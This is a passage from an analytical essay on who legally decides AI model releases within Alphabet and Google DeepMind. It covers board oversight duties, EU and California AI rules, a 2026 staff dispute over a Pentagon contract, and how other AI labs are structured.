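The framework does not mention DeepMind Technologies or its directors. It uses "Google" throughout, where earlier versions used "Google DeepMind", a change the GovAI writer also noticed. The directors' statement for 2024 does not give the directors a role in releases, and no other known public document does.

This absence of evidence doesn't prove that the directors have no role in safety decisions. Kenneth Yi or Valentine Bohan might sit on the Launch Review forum, or the board might receive a copy of every safety case. A private resolution could require management to get the directors' consent before DeepMind Technologies hands over certain research.

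Still, Google could have mentioned the board when it added a section on governance to the framework in April 2026. A veto held by directors with legal duties would have been more reassuring than a general reference to "escalation procedures", so the omission is some evidence that Yi and Bohan do not normally decide on releases.

### Alphabet's board

Alphabet's directors rank above every manager in the group. Some of them sit on the AGI Futures Council, through which they hear about AI risk. The council advises both management and Alphabet's board, so these directors help advise a board they belong to.

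The Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board has traditionally overseen the group's major risks. By 2024 its written remit included privacy, security, competition, human rights and reputation, and was broad enough to include AI but did not name it. Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm, made a shareholder proposal that year to add AI explicitly. The board replied that it already oversaw AI, and the proposal failed. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes, so a proposal that both oppose cannot pass.

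In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. These commitments were part of a settlement with shareholders who had sued its directors over alleged breaches of competition law. The lawsuit was not about AI safety, but the committee could naturally oversee compliance with AI laws as well.

#### The duty to watch for trouble

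Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so its directors have a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million to resolve claims, including claims that it paid doctors to refer patients to it. Its shareholders said the directors should have noticed. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches it. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make directors liable.

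Shareholders hardly ever won these cases until *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria in its products killed three people in 2015. Managers had received warnings about contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular reports on food safety, and its minutes did not show that it had discussed the warnings. The company argued that it had followed food safety rules and that inspectors visited its factories. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" and the board itself had to make some effort to monitor it.

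The safety of frontier models might count as mission critical for Alphabet too, because Alphabet is spending enormous sums on AI and building it into nearly all its products. The comparison with Blue Bell is imperfect, since Blue Bell made only ice cream and Alphabet still earns most of its money from advertising.

To meet their duty of oversight, Alphabet's directors would need regular reports on safety tests and would have to respond to serious warnings, but they would not have to reach a safe decision. Suppose managers told the board that a new model had a 5% chance of helping someone start a pandemic, and the directors questioned them for a day, took outside advice and approved the release. A court would probably find that the directors had met the duty, provided the release was legal.

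Delaware courts also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a claim against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because the duty of oversight does not make directors liable for failing to predict a bad business outcome. Laws that require a company to test its AI models or report accidents therefore make this duty more useful, because a board that ignores whether the company complies is ignoring a legal obligation.

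In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers as well as directors have a duty of oversight. Pichai is both at Alphabet. If safety staff sent him alarming test results and he deliberately ignored them, shareholders could have a claim against him.

Alphabet's shareholders can enforce this duty on the company's behalf, while nobody outside the group can normally enforce the duties Yi and Bohan owe DeepMind Technologies. But a *Caremark* claim usually follows a disaster, and shareholders must prove bad faith, which is hard. The duty gives nobody a veto, but it does give Alphabet's board a reason to ask about safety beforehand.

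### Which company the AI rules bind

#### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the company mainly responsible for a general-purpose model is its "provider", the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. Google sells Gemini under its own name, so the provider is probably Google LLC, though it could be Google Ireland Limited, which supplies many of the group's services in Europe. DeepMind Technologies would not become the provider just by doing research for one of them.

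Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Google has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the organisation. They can assign oversight to a board committee, but they don't have to involve the board of each subsidiary.

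The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. Google could challenge a decision in court, but Alphabet could not replace the officials who made it. The Commission therefore has a kind of independence that Yi and Bohan lack, although its power covers only the European market.

#### California's SB 53

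SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a very large model. Its stricter rules apply if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a rich group from avoiding those rules by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary.

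Google LLC is probably the developer of Gemini, but DeepMind Technologies might also be one. If DeepMind's researchers designed a model and started training it on another Alphabet company's computers, a court would have to decide which company had "initiated the training". If the court decided that DeepMind had, DeepMind could have legal duties of its own that Alphabet could not waive.

California law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so Google's promise to get approval before a release now has some legal force. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But Google writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes important changes within 30 days and explains them. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, and it requires developers to tell the state about serious safety incidents. It does not set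 a maximum level of risk for releasing a model.

#### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are among six companies that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The reported commitments are in the names of the large companies, so DeepMind Technologies does not appear to have made any itself.

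An auditor might still help the subsidiary's directors. If the auditor found that managers were launching models without proper approval, Yi and Bohan could ask for the report and, if Google shared it, use it to question what their company was supplying.

### The dispute over military work

Many of Google DeepMind's staff have opposed Google's management over military contracts. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, and in early 2026 researchers tried to stop its classified deal with the Pentagon or attach conditions to it.

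The Pentagon had been asking AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. In late February it threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless the company gave up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Before the deadline passed, Alex Turner, the safety researcher who later resigned, started a petition at Google in which about 250 employees asked Jeff Dean, then chief scientist, to do everything he could to stop a deal that allowed similar uses.

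Dean had some influence because he was helping to lead Gemini and would have been very hard to replace. In 2018 he, Hassabis and DeepMind itself had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon carried out its threat. In March 2026 Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's action. The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more worried that Google might back out of a deal.

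Turner also wrote a 25-page plan for a review body of seven senior staff, whom the chief scientist would appoint. Google's cloud business, which sells to governments, would get two seats. The body could only give advice or delay a contract by up to ten days, but all AI staff would learn in a yearly report if managers had overridden it. By Turner's account, Hassabis passed the plan to senior policy staff on 1 April, and they had not given a view on it when Google signed later that month.

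The plan was much more modest than what DeepMind's founders had wanted. Google would still have been free to sign any contract it liked, though with some embarrassment. A body like this might work if managers cared what their staff thought, but managers could also have abolished this one after giving notice.

#### What Google agreed to, and why

According to press reports, the contract includes a statement that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also gives Google no veto over the government's lawful operational decisions, and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The statement is therefore closer to a shared expectation than to a limit Google could enforce.

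It isn't publicly known who gave the deal final approval. The employees who opposed it addressed their open letter to Pichai, which suggests they thought the decision was his. Google's business with the US government usually goes through its cloud division and a subsidiary, Google Public Sector. Nothing public indicates that anyone consulted the directors of DeepMind Technologies, even though their company's research may well have gone into Gemini.

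Hassabis defended Google's position in an interview, saying that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could assume democratic values would win, and that Google needed to work with governments. He also said that Google's principles had not really changed, because the benefits of a project must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

Turner objected that a company which decides each case on its merits hasn't committed itself to anything. He also doubted that Google could weigh the harms of a classified contract, since the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Google how it uses the model. Google could reply that its competitors had signed similar deals, and that an elected government should decide how to defend a country. That is a good reason for a company not to want a veto over military operations, but it doesn't answer the objection about information, because Google can't know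 whether the benefits outweigh the harms without knowing what the harms are.

Internal review has stopped at least one military project. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It told the government that it lacked the resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's managers are evidently willing to turn down some military work, but they kept the power to decide which, and staff who disagreed could only persuade them, embarrass them or leave.

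### Other AI units

Many of Google's competitors also develop AI inside a larger company, but not always through a subsidiary.

| Unit | Legal form | Wholly owned? | Known directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now also called SpaceXAI | Separate company when SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | Yes, after the purchase | Elon Musk was the only listed director when it began in 2023; current directors not confirmed |
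| Microsoft AI | Division of Microsoft | Does not apply | None of its own |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division of Meta | Does not apply | None of its own |
| Isomorphic Labs | Separate UK company, controlled by Alphabet | Probably not, since outside investors put money in during 2025 | Not confirmed here; Hassabis is chief executive |

Microsoft AI and Meta's laboratory have leaders but no statutory boards, so only the directors of the companies they belong to have duties covering their work. Mustafa Suleyman, who was on DeepMind's board before the sale to Google, became the first head of Microsoft AI in 2024. His job there was bigger than that of most subsidiary directors, but he held it as an employee whom Microsoft's chief executive could replace.

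*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research organisation METR, lists published safety policies from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Under the 2025 policies, executive officers or their delegates made the final decision on a risky model at Microsoft, and a leadership team made it at Meta. Both policies were a little clearer than Google's about who decides, but they still left the decision to management.

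xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. It gave up that status in 2024, according to CNBC, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own mission. Musk controlled xAI, so no independent shareholder was in a position to insist that it keep the purpose. SpaceX could restore the purpose now, and could also remove it again.

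Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, differs most from the other units. In 2025 it raised $600 million in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. If Thrive and the other investors hold shares in the company itself, its directors have to act for the benefit of several members, not just Alphabet. An outside shareholder could sue over unfair treatment, as Saxon Woods did, and Alphabet could not remove an entrenched article by itself. The investors could use those rights to protect a safety rule, but they invested to make money and might be as keen as Alphabet to release a product.
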